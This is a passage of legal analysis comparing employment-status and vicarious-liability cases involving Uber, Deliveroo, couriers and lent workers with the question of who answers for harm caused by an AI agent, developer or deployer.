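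The two judges also disagreed with the majority about which hours to consider. The majority treated the drivers' freedom over their hours as neutral, because the question was their status while on the app. The two judges accepted this for the control test but thought it could distort the other tests. Mr Rama was also a part-time chef, and three of the four drivers had signed up with rival apps. Someone like that looks more independent over a whole week than during a single trip. A court would have to make a similar choice about an AI agent, which may look like part of the deployer's staff during one task even if the deployer's competitors use the same model that week.

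The two judges listed four factors that pointed away from employment: intention, the drivers' choice of hours, their freedom to work for others, and their ownership of the cars. The majority listed fewer. They accepted that supplying a car and a phone pointed towards independence, though the lower courts had treated this as neutral. The right to work for rivals also looked like a strong sign of independence, but the Court of Appeal had found that drivers could not realistically run two apps at once because Uber tracked them so closely. The majority also discounted the drivers' tax deductions for car costs, while the other two judges would have given them some weight.

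Justice Glazebrook's remark that "incentives can amount to control and do in this case" may be the most useful sentence for other kinds of work. Nobody at Uber ordered drivers to work on Friday night, but the points scheme gave them a strong incentive to do so.

The majority gave the reasons for control a little more weight than Leggatt did. They accepted that the purpose of control can matter, because a business needs some control even over an independent contractor. But they found that Uber's control went beyond what efficiency and safety required. They also warned against reading too much into foreign decisions, since statutes and Uber's terms differ from place to place, and noted that Uber had won several cases in Australia and an earlier one in New Zealand.

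### The Deliveroo riders and their substitutes

The UK Supreme Court ruled against Deliveroo's riders in *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023) because they did not have to do the work themselves. A union wanted Deliveroo to bargain with it over the conditions of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in north London. Their contract let riders send someone else to make a delivery without asking Deliveroo, before or after accepting the order. The main exception was that they could not send anyone whose own contract Deliveroo had ended for serious misconduct.

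The Central Arbitration Committee, which decides such requests, found that the riders' right of substitution was genuine and that they were therefore not "workers". On the remaining question, the UK Supreme Court held that the riders were also not in an employment relationship for the purposes of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to join a trade union. The court said that a right of substitution this broad was, on its face, "totally inconsistent" with an obligation to do the work personally. It contrasted an earlier case in which a plumber could send a replacement only from among the same company's plumbers.

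Hardly any riders used the right to send a substitute, because a rider who did not want to work could stay offline. One rider who used it regularly kept 15 to 20% of the fee and paid the rest to the substitute. The committee was puzzled that Deliveroo would spend money choosing and training riders who could hand the job to somebody else, but it did not think the clause was a sham.

Deliveroo also introduced the contract shortly before the first hearing, which looks bad. The old contract involved much more control, including strict rules on uniform. The committee appears to have accepted that Deliveroo could make the change even if its aim was to defeat the claim. So a business can avoid obligations by giving up control. Deliveroo changed what its riders were entitled to do, unlike the building manager who merely stops reading the heating agent's logs. But it could still end a contract on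 a week's notice, and riders risked this if they or their substitutes were persistently slow.

Personal service makes little sense as a test for software, because nobody minds whether the copy of a model that starts a task also finishes it. It may matter who can replace the model. If the building manager can switch to another developer's model at any time, that is more like an employer replacing a caretaker than a rider sending a friend in their place.

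### How legislators responded

In November 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, a ballot measure sponsored by the platform companies. It makes app-based drivers independent contractors if the company meets four conditions. The company must not fix drivers' hours, require them to accept particular requests to keep their access to the app, stop them from working for rival apps when they are not on a job, or bar them from other lawful work. In return, drivers received some benefits, including guaranteed minimum pay for time spent on trips. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

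New Zealand's Employment Relations Amendment Act 2026 takes a similar approach by excluding "specified contractors" from the definition of an employee. Broadly, they need a written agreement describing them as independent, freedom to work for others, and either freedom over their hours or a right to subcontract. They must also be able to turn down extra work without losing the arrangement, and must have had a reasonable chance to take advice before signing. Uber's terms already gave drivers several of these freedoms on paper. The judges in *Rasier* had looked beyond the written label, but the Act makes it matter again, though only as one of several conditions.

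Both laws leave intact the courts' findings about how Uber steers its drivers, but change the legal result of those findings for a particular group of people. Their conditions are useless for classifying an AI agent, because an agent can't choose its own hours or take another job.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, by contrast, creates a presumption of employment where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove that the person is self-employed, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal newsletter. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that people working through platforms gain the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working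 conditions.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had listed only three, without Lithuania. Most EU governments, then, have promised the presumption but not yet enacted it.

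A presumption of employment does not always identify the employer, even where it applies. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss German food delivery, where platforms use riders supplied by subcontractors. The upper house of the German parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help. The shopkeeper has much the same difficulty identifying who is responsible for the heating agent.

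The directive protects people who work through platforms, so it doesn't directly help someone harmed by software. Its method might still be worth copying. A legislature could provide that once a claimant shows a company directed an AI agent's work, a court must treat the company as the agent's employer unless the company proves otherwise. This would help claimants because the company usually holds the logs.

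### Matching the platform's controls to an AI agent's

Most of the controls in the Uber cases have some counterpart for AI agents, but different parties hold them, and some of the matches are poor.

| Uber's control over drivers | Counterpart for an AI agent | Usual holder | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivating an account | Revoking the agent's access to tools | Deployer | Good |
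| | Suspending a customer's access to the model | Developer | Poor, since this cuts off a customer |
| Ratings | Feedback used in training | Developer | Partial, since training changes the model itself |
| Fixed contract terms | System prompt and baseline rules | Deployer and developer | Fairly good |
| | Usage policy | Developer | Poor, since the policy binds customers |
| Hiding destinations and contact details | Limits on the data and tools the agent can reach | Deployer | Good |
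| Tracking location | Interaction log | Deployer or developer | Good |
| Penalties for refusing trips | Training the model to refuse less often | Developer | Poor, since the agent loses nothing by refusing |

Uber's contract allowed it to deactivate a driver for any reason at its "sole and reasonable discretion". A deployer has a similar power over an AI agent. The building manager can withdraw the agent's access to the boiler at any time and give the job to a caretaker. A developer can also stop the agent by suspending the manager's account for breaking its rules, but it does so as the manager's supplier. An electricity company can likewise cut off a factory that does not pay without becoming the employer of the people who work there.

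A usage policy is the developer's list of what customers may and may not do with its model. Like Uber's terms, it is usually not negotiable. It binds the deployer, so if the developer is in Uber's position, the deployer is in the driver's, and the question is whether the deployer is really in business on its own account. The building manager plainly is, even under a strict usage policy. It sets its own charges, deals directly with its tenants and keeps any goodwill it earns, none of which Uber's drivers could do.

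A small firm that resells a developer's agent might be closer to the drivers. It would have little more independence than Mr Aslam had if the developer set the price, collected the money, handled complaints, barred the firm from contacting customers outside the app and closed its account if ratings fell. A court might then see the developer as the business supplying the service and the firm as part of that business, however the contract describes them.

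Ratings need more care as evidence of control over an AI agent. Passengers' scores affect one driver, who can try to improve. When a developer trains a model on users' feedback, the model's behavior changes for everyone who uses the new version, including people who never rated anything. A developer may also collect feedback without training on it, so a thumbs-down button proves very little. Anyone relying on ratings should find out who sees them and what that party does with them. If a deployer reads the scores each week and rewrites the system prompt in response, it is managing the agent's performance much as Uber managed its drivers'.

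A marketplace that lists agents built by many companies, with prices set by those companies and published ratings, is like the hotel website, and its operator can fairly argue that it only makes introductions. A developer that takes a customer's request, sends its own standard agent and charges its own price is much more like Uber. On this comparison, the developer in the apple tree case is in Uber's position. So is the manager in the burst-pipe case, because it offers tenants a standard service on terms it has fixed.

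### A driver's will and a model's training

Nearly all of Uber's methods of control, such as points, surge prices and the threat of deactivation, work because drivers need the money. An AI agent does not need money, and a deployer can remove its option to refuse instead of penalizing refusal. Uber needed penalties and rewards because it could not control drivers' actions directly. The absence of penalties and rewards should therefore not count in a defendant's favor.

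Most of the factors that counted against employment also depended on the drivers having a will of their own. The four drivers had intentions about their status, owned their cars, chose their hours and could work elsewhere. An AI agent cannot have a business of its own under present law, so the own-business test always gives the same result. The agent looks more like an employee than any driver does, but only because evidence that might show otherwise cannot exist. A court should instead ask the own-business question about the developer and the deployer, since either may be running an independent business.

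The other large difference is that a developer trains the agent, shaping the tendencies that determine how it responds to an instruction. Uber influences drivers from outside, by changing what they see and what they earn. No employer has ever had a developer's kind of control over a human being, but that control may not make the developer the employer in every case.

A developer that has only released its model's weights is in a similar position to a driving school. The school may have taught a taxi driver almost everything he knows about driving, including a bad habit at junctions, but it is not liable as his employer when he hits a cyclist ten years later, because it has no right to tell him where to go or how to drive. If the developer trained the model carelessly, the claim against it is for its own carelessness.

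The comparison is weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own servers. Unlike the school, which can no longer correct its former pupil's habits, the developer can retrain the model or change its baseline rules. That gives it a continuing right to affect how the work is done, which a court applying the control test would have to take into account. The court would still have to weigh the developer's power over the model's behaviour everywhere against the manager's power over what the agent could do in this boiler room.

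## Who paid when a platform worker hurt someone

When someone injured by a platform worker sues the platform, the company usually replies that the worker was an independent contractor. Several claimants have won anyway, but on different legal grounds, only some of which a stranger such as the shopkeeper could use.

### The cyclist in the green jacket

In December 1994 a cyclist riding on a Sydney footpath knocked down Gary Hollis. The cyclist left and nobody ever identified him, but his jacket had "Crisis Couriers" on it. Vabu, the company that traded under that name, had 25 to 30 bicycle couriers and maintained that they were independent contractors.

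In *Hollis v Vabu Pty Ltd* (2001), five judges of the High Court of Australia held jointly that a bicycle courier who injured Hollis was Vabu's employee. Vabu had to pay A$176,313 for a knee injury that needed surgery and never fully healed. A state appeal court had earlier held, in a dispute about pension contributions, that Vabu's couriers were not employees. Hollis's lawyers had conceded the point on his first appeal, but the High Court let him reopen it.

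The five judges relied on how the couriers worked. The job took no special skill, and a courier could not build goodwill of his own. He had to start at a fixed time, take whatever deliveries the fleet controller radioed to him, and accept a rate of pay that did not change between 1994 and 1998. If he refused a job, he lost his place. He owned his bicycle, but it was cheap and he could ride it at weekends. The pensions case had mostly been about motor vehicles, which cost much more to run, and the judges said that a larger investment in equipment might lead to a different result. An Uber driver, who supplies a car, would therefore have a harder case under *Hollis* than a cyclist.

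Vabu's uniform also counted against it. The company told couriers that they were "a direct representation of the company", and the judges thought its way of working encouraged pedestrians to see them as its staff. The uniform was evidence of the relationship between Vabu and its courier, so even a stranger like Hollis, who had not hired the cyclist or trusted him because of the uniform, could rely on it.

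The judges also wanted to deter future accidents. Vabu had known for some time that many of its couriers broke traffic rules and endangered pedestrians, but it had let schemes for identifying individual riders lapse. It also made couriers pay the first part of any insurance claim, which discouraged them from reporting accidents.

Vabu was liable although nobody knew which courier had hit Hollis. The courier's jacket showed whose work the courier was doing. If a court accepted the employment analogy for AI agents, an injured person should not need to know which copy of a model did the damage either, provided that there was evidence of whose work it was doing. In the burst-pipe case, a record of the command reaching the heating controller through the manager's account would provide that evidence.

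Justice McHugh agreed that Vabu was liable, but he thought the courier was an agent who represented Vabu in carrying out its contracts with customers, rather than an employee or an independent contractor. That description would suit many AI agents better than "employee" does, but the other five judges did not adopt it. In the later case about the assistant priest, Australian courts refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships that merely resemble employment. *Hollis* is consistent with that refusal because the court found that the courier was an ordinary employee.

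### Passengers against Uber

The largest group of injury claims against a platform comes from American passengers who say that Uber drivers sexually assaulted or harassed them. A judicial panel brought 22 federal lawsuits together in October 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco manages them, and by April 2026 the group had grown to more than 3,100. About 500 more were in the California state courts.

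Uber won the first trial, held in state court in September 2025. According to Carrier Management (2026), the jury found that Uber was negligent about safety, but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in causing the woman's harm. Causation is much easier to prove in a vicarious claim, because the passenger has to show that the driver caused her harm, not that the company's carelessness did.

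The first federal trial ended differently, with a jury ordering Uber on 5 February 2026 to pay Jaylynn Dean $8.5 million (Grantham-Philips and Golden, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million after being found liable*, 2026). Dean alleged that in November 2023, when she was 19, an Uber driver in Arizona stopped the car partway through a ride, got into the back seat and raped her. The jury found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent", but it rejected her claims that Uber was negligent and that its app was defective. She had also asked for more than $120 million in punitive damages, but Courthouse News reports that the jury awarded none.

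Dean had strong evidence on the claims she lost. JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* (2026) reports that an internal Uber algorithm scored the trip's risk at 0.81 out of 1 and that the app then sent the driver without warning her. She also argued that the app should have let women ask for a woman driver, as its rival Lyft did. Uber answered that the lack of this option could not have caused the assault, because she had the Lyft app on her phone and chose Uber, according to the Daily Journal's *Lyft sexual assault cases consolidated as Uber hit with $8.5M verdict*. In a suit over an AI agent, a log showing that the company's own system flagged a risk may therefore not be enough to prove negligence.

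Apparent agency makes a business liable if its own conduct led someone to reasonably believe that the wrongdoer worked for it, and that person relied on the belief. The business need not have employed or controlled the wrongdoer. Dean's lawyers argued that Uber spends billions of dollars to make passengers feel that they are riding with Uber. Best Law Firms' *Uber's Fight Over Sexual Assault Claims* quotes a juror who had noticed the phrase "your Uber driver" in Uber's social media and thought it was "easy for her to believe that he's an employee".

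Uber is contesting the verdict. It objects to Breyer's jury instructions on apparent agency, and in March 2026 it asked for the verdict to be set aside (Law360, *Dean v. Uber Technologies Incorporated et al*, 2026), arguing that Arizona law does not allow a company to be liable for someone who only seems to be its employee. An Arizona statute could help Uber. Under it, app-based drivers are independent contractors "for all purposes under state and local laws", as quoted in *Uber/Lyft are liable for the drivers they put on the road* (Homampour, 2026), a column by a Californian lawyer who argues for holding the companies liable. Dean could reasonably answer that apparent agency has never depended on the worker's true status, but "for all purposes" is a broad phrase, and the outcome is hard to predict.

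### A duty that Uber could not hand to its drivers

The second federal trial concerned a much less serious assault. Brianna Mensing said that a driver in North Carolina grabbed her inner thigh as she got out of his car in 2019 and asked whether he could "keep her". On 20 April 2026, a jury found that the driver had committed battery and awarded her $5,000. One of her lawyers told the Associated Press that Uber itself had chosen this case for trial (McAvoy, 2026, *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver's creepy behavior*).

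The Daily Journal's *Uber liable for assaults under North Carolina law* (2026) reports that, ten days before the verdict, Breyer ruled that Uber was a "common carrier" under North Carolina law. A common carrier is a business that offers transport to the public and owes its passengers a heightened duty. Law360's *Uber’s Latest Bellwether Loss Could Portend Trouble For Co* (2026) adds that this gave Uber a non-delegable duty to carry passengers safely, like the duty an NHS trust owes its patients. Mensing therefore did not have to prove apparent agency, and the jury had only to decide whether the assault happened.

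Breyer relied on Uber's advertising and on its control over rides and passengers' safety. Courts in London and New Zealand had used similar evidence of control to decide that drivers had employment rights. In North Carolina, the evidence helped show that Uber was in the transport business, so it no longer mattered whether its drivers were employees. State legislatures can block this route to liability, and Florida and Texas have done so by exempting ride-hailing companies.

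A passenger in a driverless taxi could probably use the same argument. The carrier itself owes the duty, so the passenger would not have to persuade a court that software can commit a tort. A pedestrian hit by the taxi could not use this argument, because the carrier owes the duty only to passengers.

A third federal trial was due in the autumn, but the plaintiff, a Texan woman known as Jane Doe QLF 001, settled with Uber less than 48 hours after the court chose a jury, according to her side's lawyers in *Uber Settles Background Check Sexual Assault Case* (PR Newswire, 2026). Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* says the settlement came just before opening statements. The case therefore produced no finding on whether Uber was responsible for the driver.

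### Two arbitrators read Proposition 22

Uber's biggest known loss came in a private arbitration about careless driving. On the night of 12 August 2023, Emily Normandin-Parker, 23, and her friend Luna Moore took an Uber home from a bar in Orange County, California. When Moore was sick in the car, the driver, Vu Tran, stopped in the triangle of road between the motorway and an exit ramp. He and Moore argued outside the car. Normandin-Parker, who was drunk, walked into traffic and died.

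Her parents and Moore sued Tran and Uber, and the dispute went to arbitration, as Uber's terms of service require. The arbitrator, retired judge Richard Stone, found that Tran had stopped illegally in anger and abandoned two passengers he knew were drunk. In July 2026, Stone awarded the parents $20 million each and Moore $300,000 (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*). Uber and Tran are jointly responsible for the parents' $40 million, and Uber is vicariously liable for Tran's negligence (Fortune, 2026, *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence*).

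Uber's main defence was Proposition 22, the Californian measure that classifies its drivers as independent contractors. In a ruling in March, before he made the award, Stone considered what voters had thought they were deciding in 2020. The case for the measure in the ballot papers was about employees' benefits and protections. He wrote that the key materials contained "Not a word" about the companies' liability to injured people. He concluded that voters could not have meant to abolish that liability, and that the measure left open what Uber owed people its drivers hurt.

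Homampour reaches the same conclusion from the wording. The statute says that a driver is "not an employee or agent" only in the driver's relationship with the company, and an injured person is outside that relationship. California's statute also lacks the phrase "for all purposes", which Florida and Arizona included in theirs. Another Californian statute preserves claims against ride-hailing companies for damages above their compulsory insurance cover, which would be odd if the companies could never be liable for a driver's accident.

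Stone's reading is the better one because it gives effect to the phrase about the driver's relationship with the company, and because it would be surprising if voters had removed injured people's rights without anybody mentioning it. Uber still has a fair argument from the words "or agent", since agency mostly matters to outsiders and a measure only about wages and benefits had little need to say that drivers are not agents. The statute also applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which supports Uber's reading.

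A claimant who defeats Uber's defence still needs a ground for holding it liable. In *Rutkovitz v. Uber*, where a passenger was hurt when her driver lost control on a wet exit ramp, an arbitrator found one in a statute about transport permits. Under section 5354 of California's Public Utilities Code, if someone provides a licensed service with the permit holder's approval, their acts count as the permit holder's. Uber holds the permit, so in his award of 31 March 2026 the arbitrator treated the driver's carelessness as Uber's and called Proposition 22's classification "irrelevant here".

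Section 5354 applies to a "person", so it does not cover software. But a legislature could use the same method for AI agents in licensed activities such as transport or lending, by treating whatever an agent does under a permit as the permit holder's act. A claimant would not have to prove who controlled the agent or that software can commit a tort. The rule would not apply to the burst pipe, because running the heating does not require a licence.

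### How far each decision reaches

Of these decisions, only *Hollis* binds other courts. Lower courts in Australia must follow it, and judges elsewhere may find it persuasive.

The New York Times' *Uber Found Liable in Rape by Driver* (2026) explains that Dean's verdict does not bind the other cases. Each passenger still has to win her own case, because the cases before Breyer are not a class action. Test trials matter mainly because they show both sides how juries react, which affects what the remaining claims are worth in a settlement. The next jury may also be applying another state's law. Mensing's common-carrier argument, for example, would fail in Texas even if it worked in Charlotte.

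No appellate court appears to have ruled yet on Uber's liability in the Dean or Mensing cases. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Breyer's court, has heard a dispute in the same litigation over whether Uber can take back 42 documents it disclosed by mistake, according to Law360's *'Lessons Learned': 9th Circ. Judge Doubts Uber Clawback Bid*. If the Ninth Circuit rules on Dean's verdict, its reading of Arizona law will guide other federal judges, but the Arizona Supreme Court has final authority over what that law means.

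An arbitrator's award binds the parties but sets no precedent. Stone's award is also a poor guide to how often claimants win, because it became public only when the parents' lawyers released it, and claimants who lose have little reason to do the same. Homampour writes that Uber has won other arbitrations on its broad reading of Proposition 22, often against people who could not afford to argue the point fully, and that no published court opinion has tested that reading.

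Many people harmed by AI agents may face the same obstacle if they accepted an arbitration clause when they signed up. The shopkeeper can go to court because he accepted no terms.

### What the victim was led to believe

Apparent agency could help some people harmed by an AI agent, especially when the parties dispute who controlled it. An injured person would rely on the screen, the advertising and the messages, and could get most of this evidence without the company's internal records. The doctrine would not help someone who had never dealt with the agent.

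| Injured person | What they were led to believe | What they did because of it | Apparent agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer misled by an airline's chatbot | The chatbot speaks for the airline | Bought tickets | Strong |
| Tenant whose own flat floods after the heating agent reports that all is well | The agent is the manager's | Left the heating to it | Arguable |
| Tree surgeon who has to pay for the wrong tree | The agent is booking for a customer | Went to the address it gave | Arguable |
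| Neighbour who lost the apple tree | Nothing | Nothing | Fails |
| Shopkeeper | Nothing | Nothing | Fails |

The chatbot is the easiest case because the harm came from words. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as the business's own, so nobody has to treat the software as a wrongdoer. The flooded tenant has more to prove. In Dean's case, a human driver could commit a tort, and apparent agency only connected the driver to Uber. An English court that accepted the Taskforce's view of vicarious liability would find that the heating agent had committed no tort for which the manager could be liable, whatever the tenant believed.

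The doctrine also depends on whose name the victim saw. A tenant who uses an assistant with the manager's name and logo has no reason to think the developer is looking after the building, and naming the model's maker at the bottom of the screen probably changes little. Someone who deals with a personal agent sold under the developer's own brand has a better argument against the developer. A developer whose product carries its customers' brands is therefore hard to hold liable under this doctrine, even if it has a great deal of control.

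A business might try to prevent the belief with a disclaimer. Uber treated its drivers as independent contractors and disclaimed responsibility for them, but the jury in Dean's case still found apparent agency. Small print in a deployer's terms is unlikely to be more effective while the deployer's logo is at the top of every message. A plain warning that the tenant sees before relying on the agent might make the belief unreasonable, though few businesses will want to tell customers that their assistant doesn't represent the business.

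The shopkeeper is more like Hollis than Dean, since he had no dealings with the worker that hurt him. He can use the manager's name on the agent's account and messages, as Hollis used the jacket, to show that the agent was doing the manager's work. But that evidence would help him only if the court accepted the employment analogy.

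## When two parties can answer for the same agent

In the human version of the burst-pipe case, an agency employs the caretaker and lends him to the building manager, so either the agency or the manager could be his employer on the night he turns off the frost protection. For about 180 years before 2005, English judges assumed that only one of the two businesses could be vicariously liable when a borrowed worker hurt someone. Since then they have been able to hold both liable, which lawyers call dual vicarious liability.

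### The crane driver in Liverpool

The leading case on choosing between the two firms is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1947), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest English court. A stevedoring firm hired a mobile crane and its driver from the harbour board to load a ship. The driver handled the crane carelessly and injured a man who was checking the cargo for another company.

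The stevedores could tell the driver what to lift and where to put it, but not how to work the crane. The board paid his wages, and only the board could dismiss him. Because the accident resulted from the way he drove, not from the stevedores' choice of load, the Lords held that the board was still his employer and had to pay.

Viscount Simon said that a lender had a heavy burden of proof if it wanted to shift liability to the hirer. The lender had to show that the hirer had the right to control how the careless act was done. The UK Supreme Court later remarked that this made shifting liability almost impossible in practice, and that the Lords may well have intended that.

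There are good reasons for making it difficult to shift liability from the firm that lends a driver to the firm that borrows him. The lender chooses the driver, can sack him and will still employ him after the job ends, so it has more influence over his habits than a firm that borrows him for a few days. The injured man also needs to know whom to sue, and he cannot find out what the two firms agreed. The driver has an interest too, because an employer cannot transfer a worker's services to somebody else without his consent.

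In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith (Liverpool), Ltd* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1945), the court held the board liable even though its hire terms said that drivers "shall be the servants of the applicants", meaning the firms that hired the cranes. The injured man had never agreed to the clause, and it did not give the stevedores real control over how the driver worked. Such a clause may still decide which firm reimburses the other. A developer whose standard terms make the customer "solely responsible" for an AI agent's actions should expect a court to treat those terms the same way when the claimant never agreed to them.

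### A shortcut through the ducting

In *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005), a subcontractor called Darwell was fitting air-conditioning ducts in a factory. A firm called CAT supplied it with a fitter, Mr Megson, and his mate, Mr Strang, and Darwell had its own man on site, Mr Horsley, to supervise them. According to Pinsent Masons' *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer*, Megson sent Strang to fetch some fittings, and Strang came back by crawling through a section of the ducting instead of using the crawling boards. He set off the sprinkler system and flooded the factory.

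The trial judge held CAT alone liable, assuming that a worker could have only one employer for this purpose, as lawyers had believed since an 1826 case about hired horses. The two judges in the Court of Appeal found that no binding authority required that assumption and held both firms liable, though their reasons differed.

Lord Justice May asked who was entitled, and perhaps obliged, to stop Strang from crawling through the duct. He concluded that both firms were, because Megson was in charge of Strang's work and Horsley was the foreman on the spot (Fenwick Elliott, *Dispatch issue 66*, 2005). Lord Justice Rix doubted that liability should depend on control alone. He thought both employers should be liable for a worker who was so much a part of both their businesses that it was just to hold both responsible.

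May's approach will rarely make two firms liable. He thought that two firms would not often share control, and that when they did, their shares would very probably be equal. He also thought dual liability very unlikely if one of the firms was at fault, because the claimant could then sue that firm directly. Rix's approach can apply to firms with unequal control, and the UK Supreme Court preferred it in the case about the teaching brothers. A court must now examine the worker's relationship with each defendant separately. In *Viasystems*, each of the two firms had to bear half the loss.

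### When the client is only a client

Anyone relying on *Viasystems* must now take account of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Stephanus Bernardus Burger v Risk Solutions BG Limited & Anor* (2026). Two doormen at a Wetherspoon pub restrained Mr Burger so violently that they dislocated his hip. They worked for Risk Solutions, a security company Wetherspoon had hired. Risk Solutions had since ceased to exist and had no valid insurance, so Burger could recover only from Wetherspoon. A county court judge awarded him £69,775.50, partly because the doormen were an established team and security was integral to the pub's business.

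Wetherspoon won on appeal. Lord Justice Newey held that a client is not usually liable for the employees of a truly independent contractor, even if their work is important to the client. Wetherspoon had set service standards and could ask for a doorman to be replaced, but Risk Solutions had agreed to manage and direct the doormen itself. The client may still be liable if the contractor's independence is not genuine, or if there has been "effectively and substantially a transfer of control and responsibility" to the client.

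Those last words come from *Hawley v Luminar Leisure* (2006), in which another supplied doorman assaulted someone. The club's manager told the doormen where to stand and whom to admit, and they wore the club's uniform. The court remarked, "When she said jump, they jumped." The security company did little more than employ the man and pay him. The court held only the club liable, although *Viasystems* had made it possible to hold the security company liable too.

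*Burger* doesn't overrule *Viasystems*. The UK Supreme Court ended the case in September by refusing permission to appeal (*Burger (Appellant) v Risk Solutions BG Limited and another (Respondents)*, 2026). The best way to reconcile the two decisions is probably to look at what each supplier sold. CAT supplied two men, whom Darwell used to do its own job, while Risk Solutions sold a complete service and ran it.

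The fit is not perfect, because a doorman who has worked at the same pub for years could well be part of both the pub's business and the contractor's in Rix's sense. CMS's *Vicarious liability and independent contractors* suggests that the focus should stay on the worker's relationship with the defendant, whatever the contractor's status. Still, a claimant who wants to make a client liable for a contractor's staff now needs evidence that the client took charge of them.

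### Borrowed servants and joint employers in the United States

Under the American borrowed-servant rule, an employer who lends out a worker (the "general employer") remains liable for the worker's conduct unless the borrower (the "special employer") has taken over control of the work in question. In *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909), a winch operator whom Standard Oil had supplied to a stevedore lowered a load too soon and injured a dockworker. The stevedore's men signaled him when to raise and lower the loads, but the US Supreme Court regarded the signals as information rather than orders and held Standard Oil liable.

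Courts do not always have to choose between two employers. Under the American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement, a person could serve two masters in a single act, as long as serving one did not mean abandoning the other. California's Supreme Court accepted in *Marsh v. Tilley Steel* (1980) that two employers who share control are each liable for the whole loss. The 2006 Restatement assigns liability to the employer in the better position to prevent the injury. If both had the right to control the worker, the history of who gave directions may show that one had given up its right. An unused right to control therefore counts for less when another firm has consistently given the orders.

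The term "joint employer" usually concerns whether two companies both owe employment duties to the same workers, which is a different area of law from liability for an agent's acts. For collective bargaining, the National Labor Relations Board formally reinstated its 2020 standard on 26 February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Formalizes Return of First Trump Joint Employer Rule*, 2026). Under that standard, a company is a joint employer only if it possesses and exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of employment. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) lists wages, hours, hiring, discipline and supervision among these terms. The broader 2023 rule never took effect, and a union is challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court (James and Blakely, *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*, 2026). The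 Labor Department's separate joint-employer rule was still a proposal in June (Gruenberg, *New Trump rule to cost workers $3.7 billion yearly*, 2026).

The joint-employer standard is a poor guide to liability for injuries caused by AI agents. An agent has no wages or hours, so half the items on the standard's list don't apply. More seriously, a company is a joint employer only if it actually exercises its control, so a deployer could avoid liability by ignoring its agent.

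### Who lent what to the building manager

A court can already apply these cases to the people who work on an AI agent. Suppose the developer sends an engineer to the manager's office for a month to connect the agent to the boilers, and she carelessly leaves frost protection among the settings the agent can change. She is a lent worker who has committed a tort herself. The developer would be liable by default as her general employer. The manager could also be liable if its head of maintenance was directing her work, much as Horsley supervised Strang.

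Software cannot commit a tort, which is the usual difficulty with holding someone else liable for what an agent does. If a court still accepted the employment analogy, it would have to decide whether the developer resembles the harbour board. In some ways it does, since the developer trained the model, supplies it to one business after another and collects the fees. If the developer is a lender of workers, it would be liable unless it could prove that control had passed to the manager.

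The developer can argue that, like the toolmaker, it never lent anybody a worker, and that even if it did, control passed to the manager. The manager could decide which settings the agent touched, so on these facts it is closer to the nightclub than to the stevedores, who could not change how the crane driver drove. Darapaneni and colleagues think that a deployer with the power to configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably satisfies the control test.

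May asks whether each of them could have prevented the act. The manager could have done so by removing one permission. The developer could have made a general rule against disabling protective equipment, but that rule would have had to suit every customer, including one who has drained the pipes and has a good reason to turn the protection off. The developer therefore had some control over the act, but much less than the manager.

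Rix's integration test is whether the agent was part of both businesses. It was part of only the manager's business, because the developer was paid for access whether the agent looked after boilers or answered letters. Both approaches therefore make the manager the only employer on the original facts, but other arrangements would give different results.

| Arrangement | Could each have prevented the act? | Part of both businesses? | Likely result if the analogy holds |
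|---|---|---|---|
| The manager builds the agent on a rented model | The manager easily, the developer only through a general rule | No, only the manager's | Manager alone |
| The developer runs the heating in many buildings with its own agent, and the manager only sets standards | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer's | Developer alone, as in *Burger* |
| Both configure the agent, watch the same alerts and can block its commands | Yes | Yes, if the developer is also paid to help run the building | Both |
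| The developer's update makes the manager's old prompt dangerous | Yes, if either could have tested them together | Only if the developer was still helping to run the agent | Both, arguably |

The control test could not settle the last arrangement. Under dual liability, the shopkeeper would not have to prove whether the update or the prompt mattered more. But the developer should be liable as an employer only if it was still taking part in the work. If it only sold an updated product, the shopkeeper would have to base any claim against it on a defect or on carelessness in releasing the update.

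The tenant, who set only the goal, is in the same position as the stevedores, who said where the load should go but had no control over the crane's levers. In *Standard Oil*, even signalling when to lower the load did not make the stevedore the winch operator's employer. The tenant is also less connected to the work than a stevedore, whose business is loading ships. The tenant is much like the shopper in an example from 1840 by the English judge Baron Parke, who warned that if benefiting from someone's work were enough for liability, a shopper would be liable when the shop's man injured a passer-by while delivering her purchase.

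### Where a model is unlike a lent worker

The driver at Liverpool could work on only one ship at a time, whereas one model may be running the heating in a thousand buildings at once. The comparison works better if the "worker" is the agent that the manager configured, with its own instructions, permissions and stored records, because that agent runs in only one building.

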